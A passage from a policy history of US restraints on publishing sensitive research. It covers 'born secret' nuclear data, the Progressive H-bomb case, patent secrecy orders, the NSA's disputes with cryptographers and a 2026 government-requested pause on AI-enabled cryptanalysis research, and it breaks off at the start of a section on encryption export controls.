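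It is much less clear that Congress meant to cover private citizens. The words "all data" and Patterson's testimony support the government's reading. In 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark saw "considerable indication" that Congress had intended to cover private work, but he also suggested an amendment to remove the doubt, and Congress did not act on it. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose 1980 article the committee reprinted, found almost nothing on the question in the hearings and debates. When the dean of Michigan's law school asked in 1954 whether private data were restricted before anyone reported them, he seems to have got no answer.

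An early draft of the 1954 Act would have ended the secrecy of each item of the government's own data after three years unless the Commission specifically found that secrecy was still needed. A later draft would have made data secret only when the Commission decided to classify it, as other agencies do. Congress adopted neither proposal. According to Cheh, the second was dropped because a Justice Department official warned that prosecutors in spy trials would have to prove that the data had been properly classified, perhaps by showing secret guidelines in court. Secrecy at birth therefore survived in 1954 at least partly because it made prosecutions easier, which was a real concern but had little to do with any special danger in nuclear physics.

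Some witnesses had already objected to treating atomic information as an exception. Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a New York bar association committee in 1953, pointed out that electronics, chemistry and aircraft were as closely tied to national security as atomic energy, yet information about them was not automatically secret. He wanted atomic data to be "born free", except for categories such as weapons that Congress would define. A panel reporting to Congress in 1956 also wanted to limit automatic secrecy to weapons information. The Commission reasonably replied that the ordinary classification system would let the military decide what to keep secret about reactors, whereas the Act gave most of that power to civilians.

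### Centrifuges and laser fusion

Nobody had to settle the status of private data in the 1950s, because the companies that worked with nuclear secrets had signed contracts or access agreements. In 1960 several American companies became interested in the gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to separate the lighter form used in bombs. The Commission feared that centrifuges would make bomb material cheaply in small, easily hidden plants. But private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, so excluding American companies would leave the market to foreign competitors.

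The Commission first offered companies access to its centrifuge data if they handed over their own results and followed the security rules. Its staff soon noticed that a company with no interest in the data could ignore the offer, so in 1961 the Commission declared that the terms applied whether or not a company wanted access.

Three years later the Commission's staff drafted a separate regulation for what it came to call Private Restricted Data. The draft stated openly, for the first time, that the Act covered people who had never worked on a government atomic project. The Commission showed it to an industry association before showing it to the public, and the companies worried mostly about their trade secrets. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that Congress would have taken the drastic step of covering such people without saying so. When the Commission published a version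 in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called its legal basis "fragile" and the rule unconstitutional, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called it a prior restraint.

The Commission's lawyers then struggled to define the forbidden subjects. A loose definition made the rule too vague to be constitutional, but the staff complained that a precise one left loopholes. The lawyers never resolved the problem. The Commission postponed the regulation again in January 1969 and never issued it.

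By then the Commission had obtained much of what it wanted without a rule. According to Quist, it asked four companies in the mid-to-late 1960s to stop their centrifuge research, and all four complied. A company that depended on the Commission's goodwill would have found such a request hard to refuse and almost impossible to appeal.

Late in 1969, KMS Industries, a small research company in Michigan, again raised the problem of a private company producing information that was born secret. It wanted to generate power by firing lasers at pellets of fusion fuel, and the physics overlapped with that of the hydrogen bomb. The Commission negotiated a contract that paid KMS nothing but gave the Commission a legal basis for controlling the results. In 1974 the company's subsidiary, KMS Fusion, reported neutrons from a laser-compressed pellet, ahead of the much larger government laboratories.

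Keith Brueckner, a physicist at KMS, applied for a patent on his fuel pellets in 1970. The government put the application under a secrecy order that October and lifted the order four years later. The Patent Office then refused the patent, saying the pellets were useful only in a weapon, although the Energy Department disagreed. Brueckner won in court in June 1980.

Under a 1998 regulation, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. This requirement is close to the affirmative decision that Congress rejected in 1954. It at least gives an inventor a document to contest, though the definition of Restricted Data has not changed. The first decision under the regulation came in June 2001 and concerned SILEX, a way of separating isotopes with lasers that an Australian company had developed.

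### The Progressive case

In February 1979 a freelance writer named Howard Morland finished "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. Morland was a former Air Force pilot with little training in physics and no access to classified documents. He put together an account of how the bomb worked by touring weapons plants, questioning people, and reading what government scientists had published, including an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy stifled public debate and hid very little from foreign governments.

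The magazine sent a copy of the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government sued. On 9 March Robert Warren, a federal district judge from Milwaukee, temporarily barred publication. At the hearing he said he would think long and hard before giving a hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then dictator of Uganda.

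Both sides filed sworn statements. The Secretary of State said that publication would spread hydrogen bombs and "irreparably impair" national security, and the Secretary of Defense agreed that the risk would rise substantially. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, stated that the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described. Physicists supporting the magazine answered that a diligent reader could find it there. One of them, Theodore Postol of the Argonne National Laboratory, used an article by Bethe as a source. *Scientific American* had published that article in 1950, after destroying 3,000 printed copies in response to the Commission's request for cuts.

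Warren considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided it would only add more opinions. He issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because the work takes a large industry and a team of gifted scientists, but that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys". He found that it contained concepts missing from the public literature. He also thought that collecting scattered public facts takes skill, so a correct synthesis can be secret even when many of its parts are not.

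Warren's main argument was a comparison of the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights". If he wrongly let it publish, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Warren reasoned that a later judge could correct the first mistake but could not undo the deaths caused by the second. He called this difference the "disparity of risk" and compared the article to the troopship sailing dates in *Near*.

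This is the expected-harm argument with an enormous H, and Warren hardly estimated the other terms. For the article to lead to annihilation, a government would have had to want a hydrogen bomb, have the industry to build one but not the idea, get the idea from the article, and then start a war it would not otherwise have started. Warren found that the article "could" help a country move faster and that publication "will" cause direct and immediate damage, but the first finding does not establish the second. Justice Stewart's standard in the Pentagon Papers case required that damage would *surely* follow.

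Warren also noted that only five countries had hydrogen bombs twenty-six years after the first American one, and he took this as a sign that the secret was hard to find. But hydrogen bombs were rare mostly because few countries had atomic bombs. Only six countries had tested a nuclear explosive of any kind by 1979, and China had needed less than three years to get from its first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb.

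The judge's best defence is that the order was provisional. Publication is irreversible, he had about two weeks and many conflicting affidavits to weigh, and the full trial was still to come. Before issuing the order, he offered the parties a panel of five mediators on the advice of the Federation of American Scientists, but no mediation took place. The Federation had warned that the same conflict might arise over recombinant DNA. The provisional order then blocked publication for almost six months, and in July the Supreme Court refused to speed up the appeal because the magazine had been slow to file.

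Meanwhile, Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the ACLU, had found a weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where scientists had designed the first atomic bombs. The government had declassified this report and a second one by mistake, and both had been available to any visitor for several years. The government admitted that the second report contained all three concepts it had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction.

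In June 1979 Warren refused to lift the injunction. He ruled that the mistaken release did not legally put the reports in the public domain, and that the government had removed them as soon as it learned of the error. He also discounted recent newspaper and magazine articles because they only speculated. Warren admitted that he could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports, but held that nobody had shown the injunction to be useless.

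That reasoning puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. A government that wants a prior restraint has to justify it, so if nobody knew whether the secret was already out, the doubt should have favored the magazine. A foreign intelligence service could have used the released information whether or not the release was legally valid.

In August Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, sent an eighteen-page letter to three members of Congress and several newspapers. He argued that the government let famous scientists publish what it now forbade Morland to publish, and he revealed substantially the same information in the letter. On 15 September the government obtained an order to stop a Berkeley student newspaper from printing it. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which the order did not name, ended the case by printing the letter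 in full.

The Justice Department dropped its case on 17 September, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October without deciding the merits. The Progressive recalls that Morland's article appeared on the cover of its November issue. A settlement in 1980 released about 95% of the sealed court papers and ruled out prosecutions. The magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000.

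No higher court has decided whether the Act covers information that a private person develops alone, whether "communicates" includes publishing in a magazine, or whether secrecy at birth is constitutional. Warren answered yes to the first two questions, at least for this article. He also rejected the claim that the statute was too vague or too broad, but he did not discuss secrecy at birth by name.

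The lawsuit itself compromised the secret. The Energy Department normally neither confirms nor denies a published account of a weapon, so that foreign readers cannot tell whether it is accurate. But to help win the injunction, the Secretary of Defense publicly swore that Morland had the general principles right. Several government physicists called this a worse breach than the article. Four of them, at Argonne, complained in a letter to a senator. The department classified the letter, then declassified it the day before a House hearing on the case in March 1980.

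At that hearing the department argued that the Act had worked, because two judges had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether the threat of the law was now more useful to the department than the law itself, and its lawyer replied that this "may very well be true". The House Committee on Government Operations heard that a prosecution would probably fail, since a jury would have to find that a private author intended harm or had reason to expect it. McCloskey thought an unclear law used as a threat amounted to "a rule of men, not of law". He proposed exempting information that had already been lawfully published, but Congress did not change the definition.

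### Declassification and overclassification

Secrecy caused problems long before Morland. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that nobody outside the Commission's declassification office knew for certain what people were free to discuss, so outsiders dared to publish only what they knew to be stale. V. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering, complained that few people could have new ideas about reactors when so few were allowed to know the current ones. Both wanted to confine secrecy to weapons, and the Commission released most reactor technology during the 1950s.

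The largest release of secret nuclear information came after the Cold War. In December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's Secretary of Energy, disclosed 204 nuclear tests that the government had never announced. Her department later published figures for the plutonium it had made and records of experiments in which government-funded doctors had exposed patients to radiation, in some cases by injecting them with plutonium without their informed consent. A 1947 Atomic Energy Commission memorandum had ordered officials to keep secret any documents on human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. These documents would not have helped anyone build a bomb, but keeping them secret protected the Commission from the people it had harmed.

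The 1998 regulation tried to change the habit of secrecy. Officials were to presume that fourteen listed areas of information were unclassified and six were classified, and to release information when they had "significant doubt" about the need for secrecy. Quist questions whether the Act permits this standard, since the Act makes the data secret regardless of an official's doubts.

Congress, however, worried that hurried reviewers had accidentally released weapons data, and it ordered new checks of files that agencies were opening under a general declassification order. In 2006 the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, found that reviewers were blacking out the number of American long-range missiles in documents from the 1960s and 1970s, even though the Pentagon had published those numbers at the time.

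Supporters of the system can fairly answer that accidental releases happen, as the Los Alamos library showed, and that the 1990s releases did not include weapon designs. But the incentives favour keeping too much secret. An official may lose a career for releasing a dangerous page but suffers nothing for withholding a harmless one. The Act strengthens this tendency because information stays secret unless someone decides to release it.

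### Secrecy or control of material

It is harder to judge whether all this slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Secrecy had its best success in 1940, before any law required it, when physicists in the United States agreed among themselves to withhold papers on nuclear fission. The withheld work included a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks that publishing the American figure might have changed the German programme significantly. That is plausible, though another German physicist traced the error to impurities, and the German army still preferred heavy water, partly because pure graphite was expensive.

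In the Soviet Union, the same silence drew attention to the American work. Early in 1942 the young physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through American and British journals for work on fission and found that the leading physicists no longer appeared in them. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to urge Stalin to build one. Spies inside the Manhattan Project later gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, and historians generally think that this saved them a year or two before their first test in 1949. Secrecy therefore at best delayed for a while a rival that already had excellent physicists.

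Opponents of secrecy argue that the main obstacle to building a bomb is obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium, rather than knowing how to design one. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced these materials, and about 4% went to the laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They had a credible design within about three years, although they did not have to make any plutonium and the laboratory told them how their imaginary experiments would have turned out.

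The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on inspectors who account for nuclear material. The House Committee on Government Operations took this reliance as a concession that the relevant knowledge was already largely public. The Energy Department disagreed, telling the committee in 1980 that keeping nuclear information secret from its creation was as vital against proliferation and terrorism as it had been just after the Second World War.

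Two later cases partly support the department's position. Iraq's secret programme, which inspectors uncovered in 1991, enriched uranium with large electromagnets, a Manhattan Project method that the United States had mostly declassified because it seemed obsolete. Pakistan built its bomb using centrifuge designs that the engineer A.Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Secrecy about production is therefore easier to defend than secrecy about bomb design, because in both cases the important knowledge was how to make the material.

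Khan's case also shows the limits of a national rule. The Commission had persuaded American companies to abandon centrifuge research, but European companies carried on, and the designs leaked from there. Khan still had to spend years buying special steel, vacuum pumps and other equipment from foreign suppliers, and stricter export controls could have stopped some of those sales.

Access to fissile material may not always limit who can build a bomb. In a 2014 article, the physicist R. Scott Kemp argued that many developing countries could build simple centrifuges with their own engineers and modest workshops. If he is right, neither secrecy nor control of supplies explains why only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and much of the reason is that other governments decided they didn't want them.

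## Government review of research before publication

The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information. An American who makes a dangerous discovery in another field, without government money or access to secrets, is usually free to publish it in the United States. The main exception is when she applies for a patent. She has to describe her invention fully, and the patent office keeps the description confidential while it considers the application. Officials can therefore read it before the public does, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets them stop its publication.

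In 1978 the NSA used the Act against two groups of cryptographers. The resulting dispute led to prepublication review, under which researchers showed the agency their papers before publishing them. The NSA is now considering a similar demand on AI companies.

### The Invention Secrecy Act

Congress first let officials keep patents secret in 1917, and only during a war. It dropped that condition in 1940, and the 1951 Act replaced the wartime laws with a permanent one. The procedure has five steps:

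1. Staff at the patent office compare new applications with a list of sensitive subjects that the defence agencies supply.
2. If disclosure might harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents shows the application to those agencies. An agency that already owns an interest in the invention can ask for secrecy directly.
3. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order. The order withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal what the application contains.
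4. The order expires after a year unless the agency certifies that the national interest still requires it. The agency may do this any number of times.
5. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, although the patent office's regulations make her petition the agency first.

Anyone who wilfully breaks a patent secrecy order risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and may lose the patent. The patent office holds that the order still covers the idea even if the applicant withdraws the application.

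The House Committee on Government Operations studied the system in 1980 and found that the Pentagon had delegated the agency head's decision far down the ranks. The patent office could not overrule these decisions. It could only point out that an invention was already in print and hope the agency would relent.

The word "detrimental" put almost no limit on which patent applications could be kept secret. In 1950 a Navy lawyer testified that a patent application for the copper paint that kept warships' hulls clean would deserve a secrecy order. The Navy later developed another hull paint, patented it openly and advertised it for licensing. The Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles in September 1970, but the secrecy order on their patent application stayed in force until February 1975. A 1971 version of the list of sensitive subjects, since released, included solar cells that converted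 more than 20% of sunlight into electricity.

The yearly review did not operate for almost three decades because the Act suspended it during national emergencies. President Truman had declared one over Korea in December 1950, and it lasted until the National Emergencies Act ended it. Orders therefore stayed in force without renewal until March 1979. The number of orders was 3,435 in the summer of 1951, peaked at 6,149 at the end of 1958, and was about 3,500 in 1980, once agencies had to justify each order every year.

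The number of secrecy orders in force later rose again, to slightly more than 6,000 in 2022, according to figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists. Agencies have typically added about a hundred a year. Most cover inventions by the government or its contractors, but a few dozen a year cover those of private inventors, whom the Pentagon's patent board used to call "John Does". The annual renewal deadline evidently does little to limit the orders, because the agency that wants secrecy also decides whether to renew them.

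The Act entitles an inventor to compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. It had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. Large companies with good lawyers did better. International Telephone and Telegraph got $1 million plus licence fees in 1961 over a radar invention that the government had kept secret during the war. The department argued that an invention that only the government could buy has no market value, so its inventor suffered no damage if the government suppressed it and did not use it.

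Since *Freedman*, a film censor has had to go to court promptly and prove its case. Under a secrecy order, by contrast, the inventor has to bring the challenge and the agency has no deadline. By 1980 no judge had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. Defenders of the Act reply that nobody has to seek a patent, and that an inventor can avoid the Act by publishing in a journal instead. This is a fair reply to a professor but a poor one to an inventor who needs a patent to raise money, because she must either give the invention away or risk an order that stops her from using it.

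### Cryptographers and the NSA, 1977–1981

Until the mid-1970s, the NSA and its foreign counterparts did nearly all the serious work on codes. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. It works like a mailbox with one combination for posting letters, which anybody may know, and another for taking them out, which only the owner knows. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon found a practical version, RSA, which still protects much of the internet.

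In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research. They suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. NSF staff replied that they had checked nearly two years earlier and found no such directive covering research. The officials said they would have to get a law passed.

That July an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published much of the new research. He warned that its members might be breaking the arms export rules by discussing cryptography at international meetings. Meyer wrote as a member of the institute, and a Senate committee later concluded that he had acted alone. Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer. At a conference that October he presented two of his students' papers himself, because the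 lawyer thought the students ran the greater risk.

The secrecy orders followed in April 1978. One covered a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee whose work the NSF had funded. The other covered a voice scrambler for radios that Carl Nicolai and three other inventors hoped to sell. Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the NSA withdrew the order within about two months. Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the agency's director, called the order a bureaucratic error because middle managers had requested secrecy for material that was already in print.

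Inman still thought that complaints about academic freedom were unfair. He said that someone who seeks a patent intends to share an invention only for profit. The House Committee on Government Operations disagreed, citing scientists at Goodyear who had applied for patents on a way to destroy toxic chemicals and planned to give the patents to the public.

Nicolai's case is more revealing because Inman had approved that order himself. His reviewers had disagreed about whether the scrambler needed secrecy, and he decided that in such cases "we should err on the side of national security". Judge Warren treated doubt in the same way a year later, but his case concerned a hydrogen bomb rather than a radio accessory. The NSA withdrew this order too, in the autumn of 1978. It then required a board of its most senior staff to approve any request for secrecy, and by 1980 it had only seven orders left,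 six of them on inventions more than forty years old.

Inman then became the first NSA director to argue his case in public, in an interview with *Science* in October 1978 and a speech the following January. He warned that if professors published ways of breaking ciphers, foreign governments would learn that their own ciphers were weak and replace them, and the NSA would lose intelligence. He also warned that professors might rediscover methods that protected American military messages, which would help foreign code-breakers attack those messages. Existing laws covered patents and exports but not articles printed in the United States.

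Inman wanted powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act, but with limits that the Act lacked. Under his proposal, restrictions on publication would cover only a small core of information, under criteria as clear as secrecy allowed. The government would bear the burden of proof, need a court's approval, and compensate anyone who lost money. The proposal was much fairer than the Invention Secrecy Act, which his agency had just used.

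His evidence was harder to assess. At a House hearing in March 1980, he said that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which the country had lost vital information through publication, but that he could not describe them. He also said that none of the ideas published so far was new to the government. The NSA was worried about what the same clever people might work out in ten years' time. The case for restricting them therefore depended heavily on a forecast that outsiders could not check.

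David Kahn, who wrote *The Codebreakers*, told the same hearing that policing ideas was impossible and would hurt the nation more than it helped. Davida doubted that officials could restrict applications and leave theory alone, as Inman hoped, because a microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into a cipher machine overnight. Inman conceded that policing ideas would be extremely difficult and said that no system would work unless researchers agreed to it.

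A committee was already trying to get that agreement. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, had set up a Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its chairman was Baum, who had defended Davida, and its members included Davida, the NSA's general counsel Daniel Schwartz, and representatives of several mathematical and computing societies. Schwartz asked the group to accept provisionally, and on faith, that public cryptography might sometimes endanger national security. In May 1980 the members voted 7–1 to consider a system of prior restraint, but put off deciding whether they wanted one.

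Few of the group's members knew much cryptology. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who attended as an observer, compared the group to biologists assessing research in physics. He added that some of them had consulted for the NSA. The House Committee on Government Operations complained that the members had not seen a 1978 Justice Department opinion on whether the export rules violated the First Amendment.

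A September 1980 draft would have asked authors to submit papers voluntarily but let the government seek an order against publication. The final recommendation, in February 1981, made the whole process voluntary. The NSA would explain what kinds of work it wanted to see, and authors could send papers for review. If the agency wanted changes, a committee of five people with security clearances could advise on the dispute, but the author remained free to publish.

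Davida dissented. He argued that restraints would weaken the encryption that banks and ordinary people increasingly needed, and that the NSA should instead stay ahead of everyone else. He also thought that even a voluntary system would discourage researchers from entering the field.

The voluntary scheme did less harm than Davida feared and probably little good. Some researchers submitted papers, and the agency asked for few changes. Others ignored the scheme and faced no penalty. In 1989 the NSA objected to the publication of a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox. Someone with a copy gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. A voluntary scheme could not stop even one person from leaking a paper, and by then cryptography had become an ordinary academic subject with journals and conferences in many countries.

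The government could also still impose secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act, sometimes with absurd results. In January 1987, at the Army's request, it imposed one on a method that Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had developed for proving one's identity without revealing a password. The three researchers were Israeli, worked in Israel and had already lectured on the method abroad, yet the order required them to warn everyone who had learned of it. After journalists and colleagues asked questions, officials cancelled the order within days, reportedly with the NSA's help.

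### The rule for fundamental research

Voluntary review began with cryptography, a supposedly exceptional technology, but within a year Inman proposed extending it to much of applied science. In January 1982, by then deputy director of the CIA, he told a scientific meeting that researchers should let the government review work on computers, lasers, manufacturing and even crop forecasts. He warned that if they refused, public anger over the Soviet Union's use of American research would lead to harsher laws.

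The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to examine the problem. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, mostly through purchases, spying and other channels, but very little from universities. The panel thought the United States would be safer if it relied on staying ahead scientifically, which requires open communication.

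The Corson panel would have allowed restrictions on unclassified university research only where four conditions held together:

- The technology was developing rapidly, with a short step from basic science to use.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon.
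- The United States was the only source of the information, or the other possible sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Even then, the panel's remedy for government-funded work was mild. A researcher would send the manuscript to the sponsoring agency and the publisher at the same time, and the agency would have sixty days to request changes but could not order them.

In September 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which says that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If the government wants to control federally funded fundamental research for national security, it must classify the research. It may not restrict publication of unclassified results from that research unless a statute provides otherwise. George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed the directive in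 2001.

NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, which excludes proprietary research. Its rule against restrictions covers only federally funded work. In 1985 the rule protected most of the people likely to make an important discovery in mathematics, but it offers little protection to a company that pays for its own research and keeps its methods secret.

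### The cryptography pause of 2026

In July 2026 an AI company could still publish flaws it had found in cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers found with the company's model Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other applied to a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

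The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better. Organisations were starting to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics intended to resist quantum computers. Public attacks could expose bad candidates before everyone depended on them.

The companies were much more secretive about their next findings. According to VandeHei, since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

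Anthropic's cryptography research has been on hold since October, and Google's effectively stopped in November, according to sources in a Reuters report carried by Geo News. OpenAI paused as well. None of this was public until the end of November. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that The Information reported OpenAI's restraint, The New York Times reported the NSA's request to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters added Google.

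On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptography in current use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told those who run the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum methods. It said in its release that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later (excerpted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*), which is a reason to hurry even if nobody can yet break the codes.

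Eight technology companies backed the call the same day. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed but could not give details. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The technical chief of Britain's cyber security agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

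Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said they had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose. They were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They defended the testing, saying that finding a weakness early gives defenders time. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

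The next day Reuters reported that the NSA was also considering security clearances for sensitive work, limits on commercial users' ability to search for cryptographic weaknesses with AI, and a first look for the agency at any significant finding. That first look is prepublication review, which the Study Group had left voluntary for authors in 1981.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role on a podcast that Sunday. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has such a strong interest in it. He thought officials were right that they should decide who does such work and who sees the results. VandeHei also called the cooperation smart and proactive, though he compared it to a secret regulatory regime.

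Altman is right that the state has a strong interest, but that interest is divided. The NSA breaks foreign codes and also protects American ones, so a new weakness can be useful to its codebreakers for as long as their colleagues who protect American codes don't disclose it. Christopher Soghoian complained that nobody outside the agency can tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). The suspicion is old. In the 1970s the NSA persuaded IBM that a shorter key would be enough for the cipher that became the federal standard, although a Senate committee found that the agency had not tampered with the design.

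The December warning is some evidence against Soghoian's argument. It encouraged foreign governments as well as American banks to replace weak ciphers, which was the loss of intelligence that Inman had feared in 1979. The agency chose defence in December, but if it saw every finding first, it could choose intelligence next time before the public knew about the finding.

Sources told Reuters that Anthropic had lost nearly two months of work to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. They said researchers were frustrated that leading American companies had stopped just when old algorithms most needed checking, and some foreign cryptographers feared that the government would classify their own work and forbid them to see it. By 7 December, large companies and independent experts were arguing that controls on research would damage national security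 (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

### How the two disputes differ

The legal basis for review is weaker in 2026. Davida received a written order under a statute, which he could show to his chancellor and to reporters. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's new proposals would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The Invention Secrecy Act is of little use because a company that finds a way to break RSA has no reason to apply for a patent. Private research is also hard to classify. The presidential order in force in 1980 barred officials from classifying private research that used no secret information, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The current order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A contract could give the government that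 control, as the unpaid agreement with KMS did for laser fusion.

Both arrangements count as voluntary, but refusing was much easier in 1981. A tenured professor who ignored the NSA's request lost nothing. The AI companies have other business with the government and want its goodwill, as did the four companies that gave up centrifuge research in the 1960s. Altman's comments suggest that OpenAI, at least, agrees with the policy. Even so, a willing company cannot consent on behalf of the banks and hospitals that use the affected encryption, and they cannot object to a request they don't know about.

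The restrictions also affect different people. The Study Group's scheme asked individual authors to submit their papers, whereas the 2026 pause covers three companies and leaves a university mathematician working by hand as free as before. The pause is easier to enforce because most people cannot carry out an attack that needs an advanced model and enormous computing power. Limits on commercial users would affect many more people. A bank's engineer who wants an AI model to test the bank's own encryption asks much the same questions as a thief, so a safeguard that stops the thief may well stop the engineer too.

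Foreign competition is the most serious difficulty for the new restrictions. Inman worried mainly that foreigners would read American papers, and withholding a paper could delay that. But Chinese companies can now look for the same weaknesses with their own models. If they are about 90 days behind, the Corson panel's last condition is not met, because the United States will not be the only source for long. The estimate may be misleading, since it concerns general ability, which is weak evidence of who leads in this branch of mathematics.

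A pause can still prevent the theft of a finished attack, because an attack cannot be stolen until somebody completes it. But the NSA has already announced that weaknesses exist, and Prince has publicly identified which algorithms to suspect. These disclosures give a competent foreign laboratory a good reason to start searching.

The pause would also have to last a long time to protect everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027. Matishak and Martin report that a presidential order from June gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to move the rest. Most of those systems would still be using the older cryptography after a pause of a few months, or even a year.

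## Export licences and built-in access for encryption

The 1981 review scheme was voluntary for cryptographers, but the arms export rules that Joseph Meyer had cited in his letter were binding. Until the end of 1996, American law treated most strong encryption as a weapon. Anyone could make, sell and use it inside the United States, but sending it abroad required an export licence, and doing so without one could lead to prison.

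### Licences, lists and deemed exports

Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president decides which items count as "defense articles", and the State Department publishes them in the US Munitions List. The list ran from tanks and body armour to software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality" (Judge Richey, 1996, *Karn v. US Dept. of State*), a description that covered civilian as well as military programs. An exporter who wasn't sure whether the list covered a product could ask the department for a ruling, but the Act barred courts from reviewing its decision to list an item.

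The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Control List, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, but encryption was still controlled more strictly than other software. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, noted that the Commerce Department exempted other software if it was already public, came from fundamental research, or was available from foreign suppliers. None of these exemptions applied to encryption. Officials judged each application by whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide the application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Again, no court could review the result.

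An item could count as exported without crossing a border. Posting an encryption program on a website was an export unless the person who posted it took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. The deemed export rule, which still applies to many technologies, covers the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, even in conversation. Under this rule, an engineer in California who explains a controlled design to an Indian colleague in the same office has exported it to India. Permanent residents are exempt, but if the colleague is on a visa, the employer must get a licence or keep the colleague away from the work.

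Printed material was exempt from export controls, so a book containing an encryption program could be sent to any country without a licence, while a floppy disk with the same program needed one. The government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

### What key length means

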